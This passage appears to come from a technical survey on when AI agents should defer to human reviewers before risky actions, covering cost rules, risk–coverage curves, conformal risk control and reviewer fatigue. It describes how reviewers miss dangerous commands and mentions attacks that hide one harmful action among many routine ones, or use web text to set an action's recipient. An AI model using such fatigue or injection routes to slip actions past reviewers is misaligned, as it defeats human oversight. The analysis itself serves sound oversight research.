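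Montreuil and colleagues proved that an obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the evidence, can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In their example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first is clearly better when used without advice. But with exponential losses, training ranks each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are its two penalties and lower is better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so training prefers the second, because the formula counts the first expert's penalty with advice even though nobody would choose that option.

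Their own method starts from one expert's answers without advice, which the log always contains. It estimates how often every other pairing of expert and advice is wrong when this reference expert is right and when the reference expert is wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, the pairing's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Every case in the log helps estimate the reference expert's error rate, even if it includes no evidence. If the company attaches each source to only a quarter of the cases, chosen at random, the method counts each of those cases four times to make up for the rest.

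The average cost was only slightly lower than with the extra-class approach, at 0.576 instead of 0.584 for checking factual claims and 0.253 instead of 0.258 for detecting fraud. All the experts were models, which can answer the same case with and without a document. A human reviewer who has read the job schedule can't forget it, so the company would have to collect the reviewer's answer without the schedule first, and that answer may influence the second one. The guarantee also covers only the class of all functions, so it doesn't establish what a small model would learn.

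### What the theorems leave out

Even a loss with every guarantee can perform badly when there is little data. Mozannar and colleagues give an upper bound on how much the true error rate of their exact method can exceed its error rate on the training cases. With 1,000 cases and a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, one term of that bound alone is about 2.7 at 95% confidence, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about three million cases. Such bounds allow for the worst possible data, and real results are usually much better. In one synthetic test with 1,000 cases, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with a lowest possible rate of 7.5%.

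The new loss reached only 17.8% in the same test. A consistency guarantee describes the minimum of a loss, which training may not reach. The loss of Madras and colleagues has the guarantee for perfect pairs and did very well on linear data, but it came last on CIFAR-10. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) argues that all extra-class losses have this difficulty, because each fix either gives the loss the wrong target or makes training harder.

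The theorems also don't cover errors in the costs. If the company enters too low a figure for a harm, a consistent loss still leads the agent to the best rule for that figure. All of these results assume that future plans resemble the ones in the log, so they don't apply to an agent that starts work in a department whose machines it has never seen.

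## How much harm gets through at a given rate of asking?

An agent that asks more often usually lets less harm through. How much less depends on how well it ranks its plans by risk. The guarantees for training losses don't establish this for a particular agent, so a company has to measure it, usually with a risk–coverage curve, which goes back to *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010).

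To draw the curve, the company gives every plan a score, such as the agent's estimate of q, and has the agent ask whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Each threshold gives one value each for coverage and selective risk, and moving the threshold from high to low traces the curve. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so an agent whose estimates of q are all double those of a calibrated agent has the same curve.

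Suppose the cloud agent's 1,000 weekly plans, 40 of them objectionable, give these results:

| Plans it asks about | Coverage | Objections caught | Objections missed | Selective risk | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 40 | 4.00% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 22 | 18 | 2.00% | 1,110 |
| 200 | 80% | 30 | 10 | 1.25% | 850 |
| 400 | 60% | 36 | 4 | 0.67% | 780 |
| 800 | 20% | 39 | 1 | 0.50% | 1,045 |
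| 950 | 5% | 39 | 1 | 2.00% | 1,195 |

The row for 200 reviews is the earlier example, in which the agent catches 75% of the objectionable plans by asking about 20% of all plans. If it picked the 200 plans at random, it would catch about eight, and selective risk would stay at 4%.

The curve shows the available options, and the best one depends on how bad a missed objection is relative to a review. Going from 200 to 400 reviews catches six more objections, which saves 6 × 45 = 270 units for 200 units of reviewing. The next 400 reviews catch only three more, which saves 135 units for 400 units of reviewing.

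A better score can reduce harm without more questions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* compares two confidence scores for the same image classifier. When the classifier answered 60% of cases, it got 10% of those wrong using its highest output as the score, and more than 20% wrong using how much its output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random.

Eliminating the risk may be impossible without asking about everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a learner that answers only when every rule consistent with its training data gives the same answer. If one of a finite list of rules is perfect, this learner never errs, and the share of cases it declines falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. But for linear rules, they constructed a case in which any learner that guarantees zero errors must decline everything. Their analysis also assumes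 that identical cases always have the same label, whereas one colleague may object to a side effect that another would accept.

### What a single number hides

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) shows that this average gives too much weight to errors the system was confident about.

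The last two rows of the table show why. The agent misses one objection in each, but selective risk rises from 0.5% to 2% because so few unasked plans remain. In a ranking of 1,000 plans, an objection to the plan that looked safest adds about 11 times as much to the area as an objection to a plan in the middle. A mistaken objection to a safe-looking plan in the log could therefore determine which of two agents appears better.

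This happened with real images from CIFAR-10. The area favoured a system that was less accurate and worse at ranking its own errors, because the better system was confidently wrong on a few pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Traub and colleagues proposed a measure called generalized risk, which divides the misses by all cases, including those the system declines. With 200 reviews, the cloud agent's generalized risk is 10 / 1,000 = 1%, compared with a selective risk of 1.25%. Generalized risk can't rise when the agent asks about more plans. In the area under the generalized risk curve, the objection to the safest-looking plan counts only twice as much as the one in the middle. Switching to this area changed the three best methods on five of six datasets.

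Either area still averages over thresholds a company would never use. If its reviewer can answer 200 questions a week, it doesn't matter how the agent would perform with 800. Two curves can also cross, so one agent is better with few questions and the other with many. It is simpler to compare agents at the number of questions the reviewer can handle.

### Rare objections and severe harms

Accuracy is an even worse guide, since the cloud agent would be right 96% of the time if it never asked. A less obvious example comes from CORA (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks each action a phone agent proposes and blocks the risky ones. On one benchmark, a general-purpose model used as a critic was 86.9% accurate but caught only 28.6% of harmful cases. CORA was 61.3% accurate and caught 76.5%.

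The two accuracies aren't comparable. The published rates imply that about 5% of the critic's test cases were harmful, compared with half of CORA's. The rates of catches and false alarms don't depend on that mix, so they are more informative. CORA flagged 54% of harmless cases and the critic flagged 10%. If both rates carried over to the cloud company, the critic would be 88% accurate and lose about 1,590 units a week. CORA would be only 47% accurate but would lose less, about 1,170 units. That is only slightly better than asking about everything, which would lose 1,200.

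Counting misses also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the agent misses ten objections among 800 plans it didn't ask about. If each miss delays a report, at a harm of 20 units, the average harm is 0.25 units per plan. If one of the ten instead deletes a customer's data, at a harm of 5,000 units, the average is about 6.5 units. Selective risk, measured as an error rate, is 1.25% in both cases.

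*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) measured a similar problem in the commands that agents send to their tools. For example, text from a web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never set the recipient. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% cap on violations across all fields could permit violations in about 8% of destination fields. In one benchmark, an agent under a 10% overall cap had a violation rate of only 2.9%, yet let through every attack on a destination field.

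Their solution, a separate threshold and cap for each kind of field, kept violations in the destination fields at 0.3% or less for all six models tested, although the agents scored only 9–15% for useful work. A company could set separate caps for delayed reports and deleted data in the same way.

### From steps to plans

A low risk at each step can mean a high risk for the whole plan. If each of 40 steps has a 0.5% chance of a missed objection and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

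1 − 0.995^40 = 18%.

Real steps are seldom independent. If all the misses fell in the same few plans, the risk per plan could be as low as 0.5%, and it can't exceed 40 × 0.5% = 20% however the misses fall. A company that doesn't know how its misses cluster would have to hold the risk per step to 0.025% to be sure the risk per plan stays below 1%.

Questions accumulate in the same way. An agent that asks at 5% of its steps, independently, will interrupt 87% of its 40-step plans.

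It therefore matters what a percentage refers to. Feng and colleagues let the user cap the share of harmful actions. A 1% cap would allow harm in about a third of plans with 40 independent actions. They describe the cap as applying to the actions the agent carries out, but their formula divides by all the actions it proposes, including the ones that CORA blocks. If the agent carries out half of its proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

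### How many plans does someone have to check?

The threshold that looks best on a company's curve may look best partly by luck, because the curve comes from a limited sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* describes a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

The company keeps some labelled plans out of training. For a given threshold, it counts the objections among the plans the agent wouldn't have asked about. The upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is the highest true rate that would still produce so few objections at least 5% of the time. The algorithm searches for the threshold with the highest coverage whose limit is acceptable, and makes each test stricter to allow for the number of thresholds it tries. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 images for choosing the threshold, it guaranteed an error rate below 1% at 99.9% confidence while answering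 78% of cases.

Much lower rates require a lot of data. If the true miss rate is b, the chance of seeing no misses in m unasked plans is (1 − b)^m. To show that b is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% at b = 0.001:

0.999^m = 0.05, so m ≈ 3,000.

This applies to a single threshold chosen in advance, and only if no objections turn up. If one does, the company needs about 4,700 plans instead. The cloud agent, which misses 10 objections in 800 unasked plans, is far from this standard. A full check of those 800 plans would show only that its miss rate is below about 2.1%.

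The checks also take time. A company that reviews 18 randomly chosen plans a week, from those the system didn't ask about, would need more than three years to reach 3,000.

For rare catastrophes, even that isn't enough. In the earlier example of a wiped production database, a guaranteed miss rate below 0.1% still allows an average loss of 50 units per plan. Showing that the rate is below the 0.002% that the cost rule requires would take about 150,000 plans without a miss, which is all the plans the agent makes in almost three years. Showing a rate below one in a million would take nearly 60 years.

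A clean record therefore provides very little evidence about such harms. Combining them with more common ones makes the sample larger, but the result then applies to the whole group and could hide a high rate of the worst kind. This uncertainty strengthens the case for always requiring approval or withholding the permission altogether.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot should ask. In one example, a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

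A language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth ("an option not listed here"), and the model gives each a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the system compares them with past cases:

1. The researchers collect 400 scenarios and label the right option in each.
2. They record the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. For a success rate of 85%, they rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the cutoff, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
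4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability at or above the cutoff. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

If the cutoff is 0.2 and the model gives 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks. If the model instead gives them 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl is above the cutoff, and the robot goes ahead with it.

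The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones. The probability of its right option is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it has at least an 85% chance of reaching the cutoff. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the particular scenarios they had collected. The guarantee also requires the person to choose correctly, and it can fail if conditions change.

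The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but poor ones lead to more questions. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time with Google's PaLM 2, and it asked for help in 67% of cases. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the plans were right just as often, but the robot asked in 86% of cases. Without help, PaLM 2 was right 62% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives. These models are very old, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents would ask, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

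#### Two meanings of "coverage"

In conformal prediction, coverage is the chance that the prediction set contains the right option, not the share of cases handled without asking. The kitchen robot had a coverage target of 85% but handled only 33% of cases without asking.

The guarantee can understate the risk of harm because it counts every case, including those in which the robot asked. It would permit errors in 15% of all cases. If all of those errors occurred in the 33% of cases in which the robot acted alone, it would be wrong 45% of the time when acting alone (0.15 / 0.33).

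Another problem is that when objections are rare, an agent can meet its target without ever asking. Suppose the two options are "acceptable" and "objectionable", and the company wants the right one in the set 95% of the time. An agent that always answers "acceptable" achieves 96% on the cloud plans. The company should instead calibrate on the objectionable plans alone, so that the agent wrongly clears at most, say, 5% of them. The cloud agent currently clears 10 of the 40 objectionable plans, or 25%. Another advantage of this rate is that it doesn't change merely because objections become more common.

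#### Whole plans

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences. For each sequence, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, and they derived one cutoff from these values. If the right option's lowest probability in a new task reaches the cutoff, the right option is in the set at every step. The guarantee therefore applies to the whole plan, and errors at separate steps don't add up to more than it allows.

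However, the cutoff has to suit the hardest step, so the robot asks often. When sorting toy food with a target of 75%, it planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended this to teams of robots. A single planner choosing for five robots with ten possible actions each would have to consider 100,000 combinations. The paper's robots instead choose in turn, and each has its own set of options, so the user can also see which robot needs help. The guarantee covers the whole mission, and the robots asked for less help than a single planner did.

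#### Capping harm directly

More recent methods often use conformal risk control, which caps an average loss. Feng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both use it. Given n past cases, the company picks the threshold with the fewest questions for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the cap.

The extra 1 represents the next case, counted as a miss. The cloud agent's 10 misses in 1,000 past plans therefore give 11 / 1,001, or about 1.1%. This is slightly above the 1% cap, so the agent has to ask a little more often.

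With n cases and no misses, the lowest possible cap is 1 / (n + 1), so a cap of 0.1% requires 999 cases. That is fewer than the 3,000 above because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, while the earlier limit holds with 95% confidence for the sample it has. Rare categories have too few cases for either guarantee. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing passwords or other credentials, and the lowest cap they could support averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model, so they had to group these fields with other high-risk ones.

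Adding a cap also doesn't guarantee less harm. On a set of deliberately harmful phone tasks, 4.4% of actions under CORA were harmful, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent running without CORA. But CORA responded correctly in 80% of tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies risk control to complete runs of an agent, so it caps harmful runs instead of harmful steps. *Conf-Gen* (2026) lets a web agent try a task several times and guarantees a minimum rate at which at least one attempt succeeds. The agent succeeded in about 60% of single attempts, and the guaranteed rate rose above 65% with fewer than two attempts on average, and to nearly 80% with more. Repeated attempts are useful for finding a research paper, but when an agent books hotels or shuts down machines, each failed attempt can have its own side effects.

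*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) caps the share of cases in which the agent acted alone but help would have improved the result. This is close to the cloud agent's 25%. The algorithm asks for help whenever the estimated chance that help would matter is above a threshold, which it adjusts as it goes. Below the threshold, it still asks occasionally at random to detect cases it would otherwise miss. The best-performing kind of score led to fewer requests than the model's own judgment for the same share of missed cases, on all 12 combinations of task and model.

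The guarantee holds wherever the cases come from, but it is loose when objections are rare. Suppose the cloud agent asks about 10% of the plans below its threshold. After a year with 2,080 objectionable plans, one term of the bound would still allow the share of missed objections to exceed its target by 41 percentage points (at 95% confidence). Actual results should be much better, as they were in the experiments, but a company couldn't rely on that.

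### Qualifying a whole workflow

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test the agent and its reviewers as one system. READY, a framework from the company Scale AI, starts with a reliability target and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. If the agent handles a share c of cases alone and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the system's reliability is

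c × a + (1 − c) × h.

The researchers tried this on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each of 16 AI systems also stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, aiming five points above the target to allow for luck, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its reliability reached the target.

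GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a reviewer and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well a system ranked its own answers.

GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2%, but the lower end of that estimate was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a reviewer. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed nearly twice as many reviews because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. For that reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range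 of targets.

The results assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but nobody measured this. Under that assumption, no system could exceed 90%, however good its threshold. The framework also includes the minimum reviewer accuracy each system would need to qualify, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4.

A target of 76% is far too low for side effects. Even a perfect record on 375 test cases would show only that the error rate is below 0.8%. READY can add a limit on severe harm, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, but the audits didn't use one.

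The audits were also easy to test because each agent had finished its work before anyone decided whether to review it, so the researchers could try many thresholds on the same saved answers. The same method would work for a cloud agent that submits a complete plan before acting. But if the agent asks partway through, the reviewer's answer changes what it does next, so the company has to run the agent again for every rule it wants to compare. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the tools, which many companies do long before a sample of 18 plans a week could reach 3,000.

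## How should the reviewer's own mistakes be modelled?

To count a reviewer's mistakes, a company needs a right answer to compare each verdict with. A patient either has a disease or doesn't, whatever the radiologist reading the scan concludes. With a side effect, the right answer depends on whether somebody would object, and that person may be the reviewer. The reviewer's verdict may therefore define the right answer or only be evidence of it.

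### Does the verdict settle the question?

Suppose a user lets the agent delete one of their own old files. They know what is in it and nobody else uses it, so it is hard to see how their answer could be wrong. If every answer were like this, the reviewer would never err, and the agent would only have to learn when asking is worth a fixed penalty.

One argument for this view is that there may be no other standard. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that nobody can say objectively which actions are too risky to run without asking, because the answer depends on context and a person's tolerance for risk. (Bank fraud is different, since people usually find out later whether a transaction was fraudulent.) Turan had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and judge 125 actions, such as installing a package or rewriting a project's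 history. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did.

When reviewers disagree, it is awkward to treat any single verdict as final, because whether an action is objectionable would then depend on who was on duty. A hurried verdict is also a poor guide to the reviewer's own preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. When a side effect falls on a colleague, the reviewer can also be wrong about what the colleague would say. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed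 standard behind all the verdicts, because without one there would be no way to measure an expert's reliability.

The second view fits most of the cases that matter. An informed user can settle questions about their own files, but for everything else the company needs a standard outside the review. It could use the affected colleague's answer after someone has explained the plan, or the majority answer of a panel. A reviewer's accuracy is then the rate at which their answers match that standard.

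This measure doesn't distinguish carelessness from honest disagreement. If a panel splits 60 to 40 over a side effect, the minority will count as wrong however carefully they read. Giving them fewer questions won't help, so the company has to ask someone else or settle the matter with a policy.

### The cost rule with a fallible reviewer

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. Let m be the miss rate, which is the share of objectionable side effects that the reviewer approves. Let f be the rate of false objections, the share of acceptable side effects that the reviewer rejects. In the cloud example, a miss costs the full 50 units of harm and a false objection costs an unnecessary detour. Asking therefore costs, on average,

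1 + q × (5 + 45m) + (1 − q) × 5f.

Proceeding still costs 50q and the detour still costs 5, which gives these limits:

| Misses (m) | False objections (f) | Ask when q is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.022 and 0.80 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.037 and 0.39 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.032 and 0.22 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.047 and 0.19 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.065 and 0.13 |

For a harm h, a detour d and a review r, the lower limit is (r + fd) / [(1 − m)(h − d) + fd], and the upper limit is (d − r − fd) / [(1 − f)d + m(h − d)].

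The lower limit rises only slightly, because a reviewer who misses 30% still prevents most of the harm. The upper limit falls much further, because an approval from a fallible reviewer is less reassuring. Suppose q is 0.3, m is 30% and f is 10%. If the reviewer says yes, the probability that somebody would object is still

0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%.

The average loss from proceeding would then be 6.25 units, which is more than the loss from the detour. The agent should take the detour whatever the reviewer says, so it has no reason to ask.

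The same error rates change the decision about the machine that may produce the nightly report. At q = 0.24, they raise the loss from asking from 2.2 units to 5.8, so the agent should take the detour. In the week with 900 safe-looking plans and 100 doubtful ones, it would take the detour for all 100, and the company would lose 950 units instead of 705.

Severe harm now lowers the upper limit as well as the lower one. If an objectionable effect causes 500 units of harm, this reviewer is worth asking only when q is between 0.004 and 0.023.

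A reviewer can also be too unreliable to be worth asking. Asking is most useful at q = 0.1, where proceeding and taking the detour both have an expected loss of 5 units. Even there, asking has a lower expected loss only if m + f is less than about 0.78.

These calculations treat the verdict only as evidence, but a reviewer also has authority. Suppose a fixed rule makes the agent ask before a deletion with q = 0.001, and the reviewer says no. The chance that anybody would really mind is still below 1%, so going ahead would have the lowest expected loss. But few people would trust an agent that asked for permission and then overruled them. It seems better for the agent to obey every no and treat only a yes as fallible evidence.

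### Estimating the error rates

The simplest model uses the same miss rate and false objection rate for every reviewer and every case. A company can estimate the miss rate by mixing side effects it knows are objectionable into the ordinary questions. If reviewers approve 30 out of 100 of these, the true miss rate is probably between 22% and 40%. If we ignore false objections, this range puts the lower limit between 0.028 and 0.037 and the upper limit between 0.17 and 0.27, which is precise enough for many decisions.

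An average error rate can be misleading when a reviewer knows some areas better than others. Suppose the engineer misses 10% of objectionable effects on test machines and 60% on finance machines, and raises no false objections. At q = 0.15, the expected loss from asking is 2.4 units for a test machine and 5.8 for a finance machine, so the agent should ask about test machines and take the detour for finance machines. If it used the average miss rate of 35% for both, it would estimate the loss from asking at 4.1 units and ask every time.

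A rule trained on the review log can learn such differences if the log has enough cases of each kind. Alves and colleagues gave each simulated fraud analyst separate probabilities for the two errors, and these probabilities varied from case to case.

#### Asking more than one person

When one reviewer makes too many mistakes to be worth asking, adding a second can make asking worthwhile. In the nightly-report machine example, two reviewers each miss 30% of objectionable effects and falsely object to 10% of acceptable ones. The agent asks the second only if the first approves, and takes the detour if either objects. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 9% of objectionable effects, and the average cost is 4.65 units, slightly less than the detour. If they always make the same mistakes, the second review adds nothing and the average cost is 6.6 units. Two engineers who know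 nothing about finance are closer to the second case.

Often nobody knows the right answers, so the company can't calculate anyone's error rate directly. *Robust Assignment of Labels for Active Learning with Sparse and Noisy Annotations* (2023) describes a standard way around this, called expectation-maximization:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Use these guesses to estimate each reviewer's rates of misses and false objections.
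3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Each reviewer needs to have judged only some of the cases. The method assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which can be a serious problem for side effects. If two engineers keep approving the shutdown of finance machines and a finance colleague keeps objecting, the method will tend to estimate that the colleague objects too much, even though the colleague may be the only one who is right. To avoid this, the company needs at least some cases with an answer from the person affected.

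Asking more people at first may also be worthwhile. In *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025), an algorithm consults many experts on each case while their reliability is still uncertain. The number consulted per case then falls quickly and levels off. A greedy version led to the most unequal workloads, which could tire out the reviewers the company relies on most.

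### Accuracy that drifts

All of these estimates become outdated if reviewers get better or worse. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Their false alarms increased, so a reviewer who gets worse doesn't necessarily approve more plans. Among people labelling simple images, the paper also identified nine who had passed attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

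Mou and colleagues adapted the extra-class loss to drift in two ways. One version has a separate output for "ask" at each point in a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred. They compared both with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time.

| Test | Ordinary method | Separate outputs | Recurrent network |
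|---|---|---|---|
| Images, annotator with the largest gain (accuracy) | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Images, annotator with the smallest gain (accuracy) | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients (AUROC) | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients (AUROC) | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, steadily declining expert (accuracy) | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

AUROC measures how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These tests used simulated experts. The simulated image annotators followed the accuracy of real ones, but the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologists' drift to make the methods easier to compare. When they replayed the image annotators' real answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

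Most of the benefit came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Without any feedback on the expert's recent answers, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points on the image test. This result is encouraging for side effects, where feedback on reviewers is scarce and nobody learns whether a rejected plan would have been fine. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a reviewer has recovered, and that employers could misuse records of reviewers' performance to monitor staff.

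Dang and colleagues allow the group of available experts to change as well. Their system learns one case at a time and finds out only whether the option it chose was right. For linear rules, and under some technical assumptions, they proved that its total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases. The bound on the extra loss per case therefore halves when the number of cases increases eightfold. Under a further condition, a fourfold increase is eventually enough to halve it.

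However, the system learns partly by choosing options at random. If the cloud agent did this with two possible verdicts and three available reviewers, a fifth of its random choices would be to proceed. That is acceptable when sorting images but not when shutting down machines, so the agent should randomize only its choice of reviewer.

### Fatigue and habitual approval

Anthropic measured how often reviewers miss an agent's dangerous actions by testing permission prompts in Claude Code on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

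Anthropic used these results to argue for making the classifier the default, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. But if the miss rate for real users is anywhere near 86%, asking would never be the cheapest option for the cloud company.

Tiredness can't explain most of these misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, is a more likely cause. The testers may also have brought habits from earlier work, or not understood the command.

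Approval rates are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the later announcement reports 97%, but careful reviewers would also accept 97% if that share of the actions were fine. If users caught only 13.6% of objectionable actions, as in the experiment, and never rejected a good one, a 3% rejection rate would imply that 22% of all actions were objectionable. That seems far too high, so real users are probably more careful than the testers were, or they reject many actions for other reasons.

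Other studies also suggest people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on permission prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. Those who wrote their own permission policies approved 67%, but they saw only the actions their policies referred to them, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

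*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Over time, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for code from GitHub's Copilot (241 reviewers) and 3.8 points for code from Devin (95 reviewers). Better code could explain some of the rise, but the reviewers' comments suggested that they were also looking less closely. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

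Some users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of the 290 reports it analysed partly to user review. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

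#### When more questions let more harm through

Suppose an improved cloud agent ranks its plans by how doubtful they are. The 100 most doubtful plans include 30 of the week's 40 objectionable effects, and the 400 most doubtful include 38. The reviewer reads carefully and misses 10% when asked 100 questions, but skims and misses 50% when asked 400.

| Questions | Objectionable effects among them | Miss rate | Stopped | Carried out | Weekly loss |
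|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10% | 27 | 13 | 885 |
| 400 | 38 | 50% | 19 | 21 | 1,545 |

The reviewer stops less of the harm with the longer list, even though that list contains more of it. To stop more than 27 effects, the reviewer would have to keep the miss rate below 29% over all 400 questions. The risk–coverage curve doesn't show this problem, because it counts every objectionable effect the agent asks about as caught.

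Turan simulated the same effect with a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. When the agent asked about 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about everything, 57% did. The increase follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real people. The test set was also much more dangerous than ordinary work, so the best rate of asking at a real company could be very different.

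An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, an agent that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. An agent that sent 26% kept the reviewer alert enough to stop the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

An agent can also take the reviewer's workload into account. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. In one example, it starts at 80%, rises to 95% and eventually falls toward 50%. Each case sent to the reviewer adds to the workload, which resets between sessions to represent a night's rest. The system learns to decide whether to defer based on the case and the workload so far, within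 a set limit on human decisions, so it can save the reviewer's attention for harder cases. At the same rates of deferral, it was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, but again the reviewers were simulated.

### Questions that wait in a queue

Even a reviewer who never tires can answer only a limited number of questions. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the experts are always right, so only the penalty for asking can vary. This penalty is a fixed amount plus the delay that one more question causes. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of clearing a question in any round. In the final round, the total penalty for asking is 0.31 if the queue is empty and 0.91 if seven questions are waiting. An answer with a 50% chance of being wrong has an expected penalty of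 0.5, so the system should ask about it when the queue is empty but not when seven questions are waiting.

When the reviewer is busy, the system gives its own answer, which for the cloud agent could mean carrying out a risky plan. If a detour exists, the agent should compare it with the greater burden of asking a busy reviewer, and take it if its drawbacks are smaller than those of proceeding.

Wang and colleagues also assume correct answers in their model of several agents sharing one person. An agent that finds the answer elsewhere can withdraw its question and avoid the cost of a reply. In simulations, their policy, which compares pairs of tasks, had an average cost within 0.07% of the optimum. When only the person can supply the missing answers, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

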